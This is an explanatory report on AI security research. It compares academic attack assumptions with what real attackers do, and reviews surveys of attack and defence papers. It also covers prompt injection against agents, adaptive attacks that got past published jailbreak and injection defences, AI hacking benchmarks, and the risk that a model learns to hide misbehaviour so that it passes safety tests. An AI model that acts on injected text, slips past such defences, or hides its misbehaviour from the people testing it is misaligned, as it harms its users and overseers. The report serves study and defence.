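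Some of the researchers declared conflicts of interest. Several work for Irregular, which sells testing and auditing to AI labs, and they helped design the interviews and workshop. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. They say that several recommendations match what these companies sell, including five of the ten most important projects: partnerships between governments and labs, auditing, agent permissions, formal verification and risk management for agents. RAND, a research organisation where other members of the team work, gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and had them look for bias. That is a serious precaution, but we still don't know what a panel with different organisers would have chosen.

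### How many priorities would become papers?

Most of the top ten would not become papers at an AI conference. Any sorting involves judgement, but a reasonable one looks like this:

| Rank by importance | Priority | What it mostly needs | Likely to produce AI conference papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | A government decision | No |
| 2 | Sharing information on threats and incidents | Trusted institutions | No |
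| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | Design and engineering | Some |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Hardware and software engineering | Few |
| 5 | More secure AI-written code | Research | Yes |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Money and agreements | No |
| 7 | Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies | Agreed methods and tools | Some |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Hardware engineering | Few |
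| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Research | Yes |
| 10 | Risk management for agents | Organisational rules and monitoring | Some |

On this list, only secure code and formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system cannot do certain things, are mainly conventional academic research problems. Work on secure code addresses flaws in the code AI writes rather than attacks on AI. So even if security's share of conference papers tripled, most of the list could remain unaddressed.

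The cost-effectiveness list is even less academic, and includes incident-response plans, technical standards and background checks for staff. One exception, ranked fifth, is threat modelling for cases in which an AI system attacks the computers it runs on.

Gekker and colleagues asked what would improve AI security, and a national strategy is a sensible answer even if every researcher is already working on the right topic. The list therefore doesn't prove that academics are studying the wrong things, but it does weaken the idea that the main remedy is to move researchers to different topics. A government that followed this advice would spend much of its money on engineers, auditors and institutions.

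The panel's concerns also reflect its focus on frontier AI. It gave high ranks to protecting model weights from foreign governments, which few adopters need to do. OWASP's practitioners, who protect different things, ranked prompt injection as the biggest risk, but none of the panel's leading projects is specifically a defence against it.

### The priorities agreed in Singapore

In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 13 countries helped update the Singapore consensus statement on AI safety research. The statement draws on earlier research agendas and went through several rounds of comments and revision. It leaves out policy research, so almost everything in it is something a scientist could study, unlike the projects in Gekker and colleagues' list. The process gives the statement broader support than a panel of 14 could provide, but participants weren't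 asked to vote, so it has no ranking, and a process that looks for agreement tends to produce a long list.

The statement includes several security priorities. For agents, these include defences against prompt injection, sandboxes that contain mistakes, monitoring that can interrupt an agent at work, and ways to trace an agent's actions. For models whose weights anyone can download, they include testing what happens if someone retrains the model to do harm. The contributors also want better threat models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. They made society's ability to withstand failures a main heading for the first time because preventive measures had not stopped incidents from growing.

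Published research matches some of these priorities poorly. In the count of the three leading conferences, 120 papers, about 5% of safety research, covered monitoring, biological risk, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, or control (keeping a model in check even if it tries to misbehave), compared with 657 on interpretability. Silva and Oduro found the same pattern using their own labels.

This does not necessarily mean that research is misallocated. A list of priorities shows where extra work would help most, and a neglected topic can be urgent without deserving the largest share of research. Companies do many dangerous-capability tests privately, and researchers may reasonably choose not to publish details of biological threats. The categories also overlap, since interpretability research can lead to monitoring tools. OpenAI's new monitors, for example, examine a model's internal activity.

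Neither count has a category for prompt injection, so papers on it could be under red-teaming, robustness or safeguards. Readers therefore cannot tell from these totals whether researchers are giving enough attention to the problem that worries adopters most.

Not every problem in the statement calls for more research. The contributors judged the science on sexual images of children and other abusive images to be comparatively mature. They considered the main obstacles to be standards, adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. Only the last is chiefly a research problem.

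### Will automated research change the balance?

AI companies want AI to do much of their research, which could change the balance between capability research and safety and security research faster than any funding decision. By early 2026, AI was generating half of Google's new code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines whether automating research would speed up capability work more than safety and security work.

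They think it might, because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher trying to improve a model's programming can run a test, see the score and try again thousands of times. If the goal is to stop a model from misbehaving, a good score may only mean the model has learned to hide its misbehavior. More attempts could produce a model that passes the test without being safer.

Within security research, the search for attacks should be fairly easy to automate, because a program can often check at once whether an attack worked. It is much harder to confirm that a defence will survive attacks nobody has tried yet.

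Suppose a lab has 90 people working on capabilities and 10 on safety and security. If automation makes the first group four times as productive and the second only twice as productive, the second group's share of total output falls from 10% to about 5%. The lab would need to move about eight people from capabilities to safety and security to restore the original share. These numbers are invented, but a lab could shift the balance towards capabilities in this way without cutting its safety and security staff.

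Automation could also help security. AI systems produce detailed logs that are easier to inspect than a person's work, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code would have more time to check results, though their employer might prefer that they work on the next model. AI could build better monitoring tools, but the contributors in Singapore warned that labs already use AI to oversee other AI, which makes it harder for people to verify that the oversight works.

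Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams'. They recommend that companies test AI on both safety research and other research, and survey staff about how much time it saves. Experiments that randomly assign tasks to people with and without AI help would be more reliable, but they cost much more. Companies could report sensitive results to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

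They also want companies to track how they divide their computing power. If companies can run thousands of automated researchers, limited only by the chips available, that division will matter more than the number of people on a safety team. A company could then strengthen or weaken its security research within days by changing how many chips it gets, and the change would not appear in a count of staff or papers.

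## Do researchers study the attacks that real systems face?

Academic papers describe attacks that are possible against some real systems, but they are a poor guide to which attacks are common. Researchers often assume that attackers have more knowledge and access than most outsiders do, and the attackers defenders catch mostly use simpler methods. But researchers sometimes find a serious flaw before any known criminal uses it, as they did with EchoLeak.

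### Models studied in isolation

Some of the strongest criticism has come from people who could compare academic papers with commercial systems. One example is *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), whose team, mostly from Microsoft Research, had full access to machine learning systems with millions of users and tried to break them.

Many of the flaws they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, for example, the next could receive an input unlike its training data, and the error could spread through the whole system. Making each model more accurate would not fix this, and a researcher who tested one model alone would never see it.

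Most papers at the time studied a single image-recognition model and let the attacker change any pixel of a picture, but only slightly. Few real attackers can change any pixel they like or need to keep their changes small. Someone who wants to stop a self-driving car usually can't edit the images from its camera, but they can project a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and it doesn't have to be subtle.

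In the tests, even attackers who knew the software and the model thoroughly seldom succeeded on the first attempt. A system can therefore protect itself by cutting off anyone who sends several suspicious inputs. Papers that give the attacker unlimited attempts leave out this defence.

Some researchers who specialise in attacks agreed with much of this criticism. In a talk, Carlini (2021) urged colleagues to attack real systems and to look for assumptions that are true in practice but little studied. In his example, malware makers can rarely send test files to the detector they want to fool, and they don't know what model it uses. Limits on how much an attacker can change the input make sense for photographs but don't matter for malware.

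### How real attackers fool detectors

The best-known statement of the complaint is the title of a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Computing a gradient means using a model's internal numbers to work out how a small change to each part of the input would change the model's answer, so an attacker can see what to alter. The team included people from Meta and two security companies. In a 2023 presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues traced the paper to a research seminar where attendees from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

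They tested this on a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of the uncertain pages until they found 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The rest were simply unlike the pages the detector had learned from.

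The 100 pages used simple tricks, and many used more than one. The phisher had changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, the logo was blurry in 23, and 20 involved cropping. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades against software that reads text in images.

This is good evidence that simple methods can work, but it can't rule out that some attackers used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker designed it. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would exclude any adversarial example good enough to make the detector confident that a fake page was harmless.

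The team also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low numbers have the same limitations as other incident counts, and later work has added little evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against systems that watch networks for intruders, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it isn't an independent check.

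Facebook's defences against spam show why attackers may find academic methods hard to use. A spammer has to get past four layers:

1. The first looks for automated activity.
2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for behaviour that differs from ordinary users', such as acting too fast.
4. The last examines the content itself, and this is where the neural networks that researchers usually attack are most useful.

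Many papers assume that the attacker can repeatedly send posts to a classifier and learn from each result. Facebook's first layer exists partly to stop such rapid testing, and a spammer who is blocked usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

A 2021 competition showed that researchers can also misjudge how much effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but fooled seven detectors. Four teams fully succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure effort in queries, and by that measure the winner's attack took the least. But the winning team had two people and finished on the last day of a 42-day contest, whereas the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. That is at most 84 person-days of work against 12, though the real difference was probably smaller because the winners deliberately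 waited to see how others did. The fourth team probably automated its attack and may have done the least work of all, so a criminal who pays for labour but not for queries might choose its method.

### What the papers assumed

Apruzzese and colleagues read every paper on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from the four leading computer security conferences of 2019 to 2021. The large paper counts of AI safety research do not include these conferences. Of the 1,549 papers presented, 88 were on this topic. Among these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. About a quarter did not mention economics, and three papers gave a cost in dollars.

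The papers also defined the same threat-model terms differently. One paper used "white-box" for an attacker who knew everything about the model except its training data, while another called almost exactly the same attacker "gray-box". Practitioners therefore can't rely on the label to tell whether an attack applies to their own system.

Encouragingly, more papers were limiting what the attacker knew or could do, and some studied more than the model itself. In one, researchers made real self-driving cars stop by projecting a flat image of a person. The system was working as intended, since it was designed to stop for anything shaped like a person.

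Apruzzese and colleagues criticized the overall pattern of research, while stressing that each paper could be sound on its own. Their criticism is fair for those years. With 63% of papers using images and 5% using the classic targets of cybercrime, researchers were not choosing topics based on what criminals attack. Image models are much easier for academics to obtain than a bank's fraud detector, which may explain part of the imbalance.

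### What outsiders can reach

Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how much access outsiders had to their systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI models or data answered at least part of an anonymous 43-question survey. Those with several AI projects described only one.

Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with what six kinds of attack require: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference. In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model's weights to work out a sensitive property of its training data.

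| Attack | What an outsider needs to reach | Practitioners who allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without the model | The model's inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | The model's inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The model's inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
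| Attribute inference | The model's weights | 4.8% |

All six attacks were therefore possible against some systems. Attacks that need only a model's inputs and outputs were possible against more than a third, but those that need its training data or weights were possible against fewer than 7%. (The figures for model stealing and membership inference differ slightly because the analysis of each also used other answers.)

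These percentages are of all 271 people, including those who skipped questions, so they probably understate the access outsiders have. For example, 32.8% said outsiders could send inputs and see outputs but had no access to the training data or the model. Among those who answered all four access questions, the share was 44%. Another 25.1% of the full sample gave outsiders no access at all.

Research and practice differ most clearly on how much access attackers have to training data. Of 16 poisoning papers reviewed in an earlier survey, 13 assumed an attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and three assumed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10% to 30% and 12 assumed less. But 71.6% of practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data.

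An attacker can tamper with public data before a company collects it. But 30.3% of practitioners used no public data, and another 20.4% took less than a tenth of their training data from public sources. Even if a company takes half its data from the web, no single attacker controls that whole half. Papers that assume the attacker can alter only 1% or 2% of the data are therefore more useful to most companies, and Grosse and colleagues wanted more of them.

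Research on backdoors matches practice better in its attention to adapted models. Almost half of practitioners (48.1%) adapted models that someone else had built, which could already contain a backdoor. Of the 32 backdoor papers, 12 examined adapted models.

Grosse and colleagues also concluded that papers assume too many queries:

| Queries an outsider could send | Practitioners | Papers on evasion without the model | Papers on model stealing |
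|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

The attacks in most evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of practitioners set a limit in that range. The mismatch between research and practice is smaller than that, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or doesn't exist. Including those systems, the attacks in these papers already threaten 24.1% of the systems run by practitioners who answered. An attack that needed only a few dozen queries could reach up to 44.4%.

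### What the survey leaves out

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through social media, personal contacts, LinkedIn and online groups for AI workers. They gave a margin of error of about six percentage points, but that figure is valid only for a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. More than three quarters of the participants' employers had headquarters in Europe or North America. Only 51.7% of participants had models in production, so some answers may describe plans for a system that no outsider had yet tried to use.

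The answers also describe the access that practitioners intended to give. "Outsiders" excluded employees and clients, and a criminal who stole a password could have the same access as its owner. Grosse and colleagues noted that their figures may understate real threats.

The survey's date is now a bigger problem. The researchers ran it within a year of ChatGPT's launch and excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. None of the six attacks is a jailbreak or a prompt injection, so we can learn little from the percentages about today's chatbots and agents.

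Agents also make it harder to say who has access to a system. A company might truthfully say that no outsider can query its email agent, but anyone who knows an employee's address can get text to that agent by sending an email. The outsider can cause harm if the agent acts on that text, even without seeing its answer. A new survey would need questions about whose text an agent reads and what the agent can do afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a similar concern from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which warned about agents with excessively broad access to outside systems, data and tools.

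### The case for studying the worst case

Researchers have good reason to study attackers who know more than real ones usually do, because a defence that works only while nobody understands it may fail suddenly if its secrets leak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that a defence must withstand attacks that people may develop later as well as those that already exist. Some real attackers also have detailed knowledge of their target, since anyone can compute gradients on a model whose weights are free to download.

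An attacker may also find the same weakness by a different method than researchers used. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to find changes that would fool a detector, but suggested that a criminal could try random changes and keep whichever worked best. If so, a gradient attack quickly shows that a weakness exists, and it matters less whether criminals would use gradients themselves. This is a strong reply to the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, but not to their complaint that researchers overlook costs and the system around the model.

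But studying the worst case doesn't tell a company how much it should spend on protection. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offered a simple way to think about this. Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, and every attack on it succeeds. A "robust" model resists these attacks but is less accurate by an amount z. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Leaving out the extra cost of training, the two models are equally good when:

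z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

If a model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and all errors cost the same, switching to a robust model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, that limit rises to 8.7 points. With the same tenfold cost but only one attack in 10,000 inputs, it falls to about 0.1 points.

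Raff and colleagues concluded that most companies should not build robust models, especially since training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary model. That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers a company uses. Laboratory demonstrations cannot supply one of those numbers, p, which is the most practical argument for more threat analysis.

### What prompt injection shows

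Another defence of worst-case research is that attacks that are hard to carry out often become easy, so studying them early gives people time to prepare. The phishing study offers little support for this, because the simple tricks came decades before the academic attacks and still worked.

Prompt injection is a better test because researchers showed that it worked in real products. In the case of EchoLeak, researchers studied a possible attack before anyone was known to have used it, which gave customers some protection they would not have had if researchers had waited for victims.

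However, prompt injection took few resources from the start. It requires no gradients, access to the model or training data, only text that the model will read. EchoLeak also depended on weaknesses in the software around the model, which critics of academic research had been asking people to study. The case supports looking for attacks before criminals use them, but it gives little reason to assume that attackers know everything about a model.

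It is less clear how far criminals have followed, because incident counts for prompt injection are so hard to interpret.

### Tests of hacking ability

A similar problem arises when attackers use AI instead of targeting it. Researchers can test how well a model hacks, but those tests don't show how criminals use it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in April 2026. It separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a way to break in.

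Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one scale of how well models exploit flaws. On that scale, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

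The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. After organisations began using Mythos to check their software, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 2.42 times its 2025 level in April and 3.62 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the organisations were also searching much harder. With 3.6 times as much effort, they might have found just as many flaws using older models.

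Other cases suggest that older models were already good at this. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the tools they had used before. Epoch AI thought the practical gain might be that Mythos raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

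Benchmarks also make an attacker's job easier in some ways. Several describe the flaw to the model in advance, and one turns off standard protections. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported significant progress on multi-step simulated attacks. But according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could seriously threaten well-defended systems.

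This uncertainty may not last long. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC issued a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the hardest simulated network the institute had built, which contained no planted flaw. Defenders who relied on the spring's results would already be using outdated information.

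### Records of what attackers did

For several months, reports of real attacks looked much less dramatic than the tests. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. It also reported that models from four companies had reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. This suggests that even highly capable models often don't need sophisticated methods.

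On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), described attackers using AI agents with software made for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's judgement that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents were faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

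Such records can be slow to reflect a rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. Both statements may be true, since the attacks used familiar weaknesses, not the newly found ones. But a company that waited for confirmation before acting could have acted two months late.

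Threat analysis can also anticipate attacks. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. The attacks of autumn 2026 broadly fit that prediction. Studying how criminals work can sometimes be a better guide to how they will use a new tool than a benchmark is.

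### What a defender can learn from each

Tests of a model's ability are most useful as early warning. Browser and operating system makers have to find flaws before attackers do, so a jump in a model's ability to exploit flaws matters to them even if no criminal has used it yet. But a hospital or a shop can't tell from a high score who is likely to attack it, or whether the attacker will start with an unknown browser flaw or a password someone left in public view.

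Records of attacks are better for deciding what to fix today. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples of what agents can now find within minutes were forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. A small firm can follow that advice without understanding Mythos.

The NCSC could report only on attacks it had seen. It also called the current tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warned that future ones might be stealthier. A stealthy attacker with a new method is less likely to appear in its records, just as a perfect phishing page would never have appeared in the set that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. A finding that known attacks were not novel is therefore weak evidence that no novel attacks took place.

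### When attacks become cheaper

Even an old method becomes more dangerous when its price falls. Apruzzese and colleagues recommended that every threat model include the attacker's costs and benefits. Suppose, for example, that an attempted break-in succeeds one time in 20 and earns the criminal $4,000 when it does, so each attempt is worth $200 on average. If an attempt takes $500 of skilled labour, the criminal will leave such targets alone. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $20, those targets become worth attacking.

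The same could happen to attacks on AI systems. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not calculating an adversarial example. AI agents now make such engineering much cheaper, so the 2022 evidence that attackers prefer to guess may not hold for much longer. Researchers could check by repeating the phishing study on current data and including pages that the detector had confidently passed as harmless.

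## Does research favour attacks over defences, and do the defences work?

Surveys of AI security research cite more papers on attacks than on defences, but how many more depends heavily on which surveys one counts. A bigger problem is that many published defences failed when other researchers tested them harder. Even so, some companies' models have become much more difficult to attack. A newer kind of defence limits what an AI agent can do once an attacker has fooled it, though it makes the agent less useful.

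### Counting attacks and defences

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University classified the papers cited in 16 systematisation papers, which organise and assess earlier work in a security field. A cited paper counted as an attack if its main contribution was to find, improve or evaluate a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it mainly prevented, detected or limited attacks, or certified that a system could resist them. Zhang based most labels on the cited paper's title and the citing paper's description of it, and checked the abstract in unclear cases. Zhang excluded benchmarks, surveys and papers with no dominant side.

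After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence.

Some of the labels are debatable. For example, tools that help people evade facial recognition count as attacks, although their users are defending their own privacy.

The ratio also varies with where the papers appeared:

| Venue | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues (189 attacks, 90 defences) | 2.10 |
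| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| All AI venues (332 attacks, 297 defences) | 1.12 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

Outside the security venues, the ratio of attacks to defences was only 1.06. The three leading machine learning conferences each had slightly more defences than attacks, so the imbalance comes mainly from security and computer vision conferences. Zhang suggests that each research community has its own norms about what deserves publication. Researchers may also choose where to submit based on the type of work, since many defences are new ways to train a model and so suit machine learning conferences.

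### How the choice of surveys changes the ratio

One of the 16 systematisation papers, on attacks by people who can't see inside a model, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. Another, on certified robustness (mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer), cites 19 attacks and 162 defences.

Adding up all 16 reference lists, before removing duplicates, gives a ratio of 1.40. Without the survey of attacks it would be 1.10, and without the survey of certified robustness it would be 1.92. The choice of a single survey can therefore nearly erase the imbalance or more than double it. Still, 12 of the 16 cite more attacks than defences, so the overall lean doesn't come from one or two extreme cases. (The paper's text says 11, but its appendix shows 12.)

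Zhang found a larger imbalance in another set of surveys, where the ratio of attacks to defences averaged 2.15 across the 15 surveys for which Zhang calculated one. But averaging ratios exaggerates the lean towards attacks. If one survey had five attacks per defence and another had five defences per attack, their average ratio would be 2.6, even if the two together covered equal numbers of each. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68. The 15 leave out a survey on machine unlearning (making a model forget something it has learned) that cites 14 attacks and 68 defences. Including it would lower the ratio to 1.45.

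Surveys take a long time to write and publish, so they cite few recent papers. The gap between attacks and defences seems to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns that this citation lag is the likely reason. The lag also makes the count a poor guide to research on agents. And the count includes only papers that surveys cite, so it misses defences that were published and then forgotten.

Research probably leans modestly towards attacks, but a figure such as "twice as many" depends on which surveys are used and how they are averaged.

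### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Zhang's main explanation is that an attack needs to succeed only once, whereas a defence must hold against every attack. A researcher can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model in favourable conditions. Someone proposing a defence has to show that it works on many models, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slow or inaccurate. A defence with a 95% chance of surviving each of ten independent attacks has only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten.

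One of Zhang's examples is gradient inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private data from the updates that devices send when they train a model together without sharing their data. This works best when an update comes from a single training example. A published attack can use that easy case, but a defence also has to work in realistic ones.

Other causes may add to the shortage of defence research. Every new model gives attack researchers a new target. Some defences need redesigned hardware or changes to a working product, which universities can rarely make. One defence can also weaken another. For example, training a model to resist altered inputs can make its training data less private. Companies also have reasons to keep their own protections secret, so the shortage may be smaller than it appears in public records.

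All of this is plausible, but Zhang has no data on how often conferences reject attack and defence papers of similar quality, which would be the most direct test. Reviewers also have good reason to hold defences to a stricter standard, because people may rely on them. Relaxing that standard would produce more defence papers without making anyone safer.

### Do attacks have to come first?

Zhang considers the objection that researchers must understand how systems fail before they can protect them. On this view, a young field should produce more attacks, and defences that come too early may be weak or misleading. Research on attacks can also reassure people. A study of gradient inversion, for instance, found some threats weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

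Zhang replies that researchers have already spent years mapping adversarial examples, membership inference and model stealing, so a better defence in these areas would now be worth more than another attack. This is persuasive for those areas. Zhang also argues that the gap between attack and defence papers should have closed as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. That argument is weaker, because the gap between two yearly totals widens whenever both grow at the same rate. The targets also changed, and researchers could not learn from years of work on image classifiers how a language model would treat instructions in an email.

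Another objection is that good defences exist but organisations can't easily use them, because they cost too much, slow a system down or require new equipment. If so, more engineering would help more than more papers. Zhang accepts much of this and widens the proposal to cover "defensive capacity", including maintenance and adoption. But Zhang adds that protections known only inside one company don't help the field learn what works, which is a reason to reward public research as well.

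The answer is reasonable, but if much of the missing work is engineering and much of the existing work is secret, a count of papers can't show how large the shortage is. Zhang also doesn't say which incentives would correct it.

### What harder tests did to published defences

More defence papers would help only if the defences worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Researchers usually test such defences with a fixed collection of known attacks, or with weak automated methods that aren't tailored to the defence.

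Nasr and colleagues, who included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spent considerable resources improving their adaptive attacks. The attacks got past all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past all eight of the agent defences they tested, with attacks that consistently succeeded more than 50% of the time.

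The pattern is familiar from image classifiers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later tests exposed flaws in most of the defences researchers had proposed without a mathematical guarantee. Those tests often used standard attacks that were already available when the defence came out, so in those cases the original researchers could have found the flaw themselves.

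A defence that fails such a test may still be useful, since few criminals have the skill and computing power of these teams. But a company that reads "near zero" in a paper will expect protection against skilled attackers too.

These results also make the attack-to-defence ratio harder to interpret. Under Zhang's definitions, *The Attacker Moves Second* would probably count as one attack paper, and the papers that proposed the 12 defences would count as 12 defence papers. Defence would then appear to be far ahead, even though the attack paper showed that most of those defences guarantee little. Testing defences better seems more important than publishing more defence papers.

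### The case that the field is making no progress

Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that careless testing is only part of the problem. Their position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which first circulated in 2025, compares language models with the image classifiers that researchers used to study. Researchers had agreed on a simple test problem for image classifiers, in which the attacker could change each pixel by a small fixed amount, often 8 steps on a scale of 255, and won if the model gave the wrong label. Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and Rando and colleagues think that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

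Attacks on language models are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning, and people disagree about whether a particular answer is harmful. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker can change. With image classifiers, it made sense to allow only small changes, because changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting way to get the answer "dog". But a language model should refuse to help build a weapon however someone words the request, so any text could be an attack. Even membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, has become vague. A model might know the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and encyclopaedia articles without having trained on the book itself.

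Security problems are harder to solve for language models than for image classifiers, partly because text comes in whole words and symbols. A program can brighten a pixel very slightly and measure the effect, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount. For classifiers, automated methods reliably found the strongest attack, and developers could train a model to withstand it. For language models, skilled people still found better attacks than programs did, according to Rando and colleagues, so developers mostly train against attacks they already know about.

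Attacks and defences are hard to evaluate because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score nearly perfectly, because both miss the same harmful answers. A defence can also score well by making the model refuse everything, so researchers need to measure usefulness too. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which can make experiments impossible to repeat.

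Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it investigates a real security problem or aims to advance scientific understanding. They want the scientific work to focus on smaller, formal problems where researchers can measure progress. Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions and suggest measuring one kind of harm at a time on models that anyone can examine.

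This advice conflicts with the complaint that researchers study unrealistic attackers, since the limit on pixel changes was this kind of formal problem. Rando and colleagues know that such problems are simplified, but they argue that a field that cannot solve the simple version has little hope of solving the full one.

### The reply

One reply is that progress looks slow because researchers are finally working on the real problem. They could have set a simple test for language models, such as letting an attacker add only a few words, but they chose to study attackers who can write anything. That problem is harder, so failure on it doesn't show that the field has stopped learning.

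Some defensive goals may also have become simpler. An image classifier must label guacamole as guacamole but never give a cat that label, so the right output depends on the image. A chatbot that should never explain how to build a bomb can apply the same rule in every conversation. Rando and colleagues respond that people can express dangerous knowledge in many ways, or ask for it in harmless-looking pieces.

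Companies can also combine several imperfect protections. A filter that misses one attack in ten is a poor defence alone, but an attacker who also has to get past the model's own training and an account ban may give up. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but they worry that a complicated, secret system is hard for outsiders to test. They say that keeping researchers out has led to serious security failures before.

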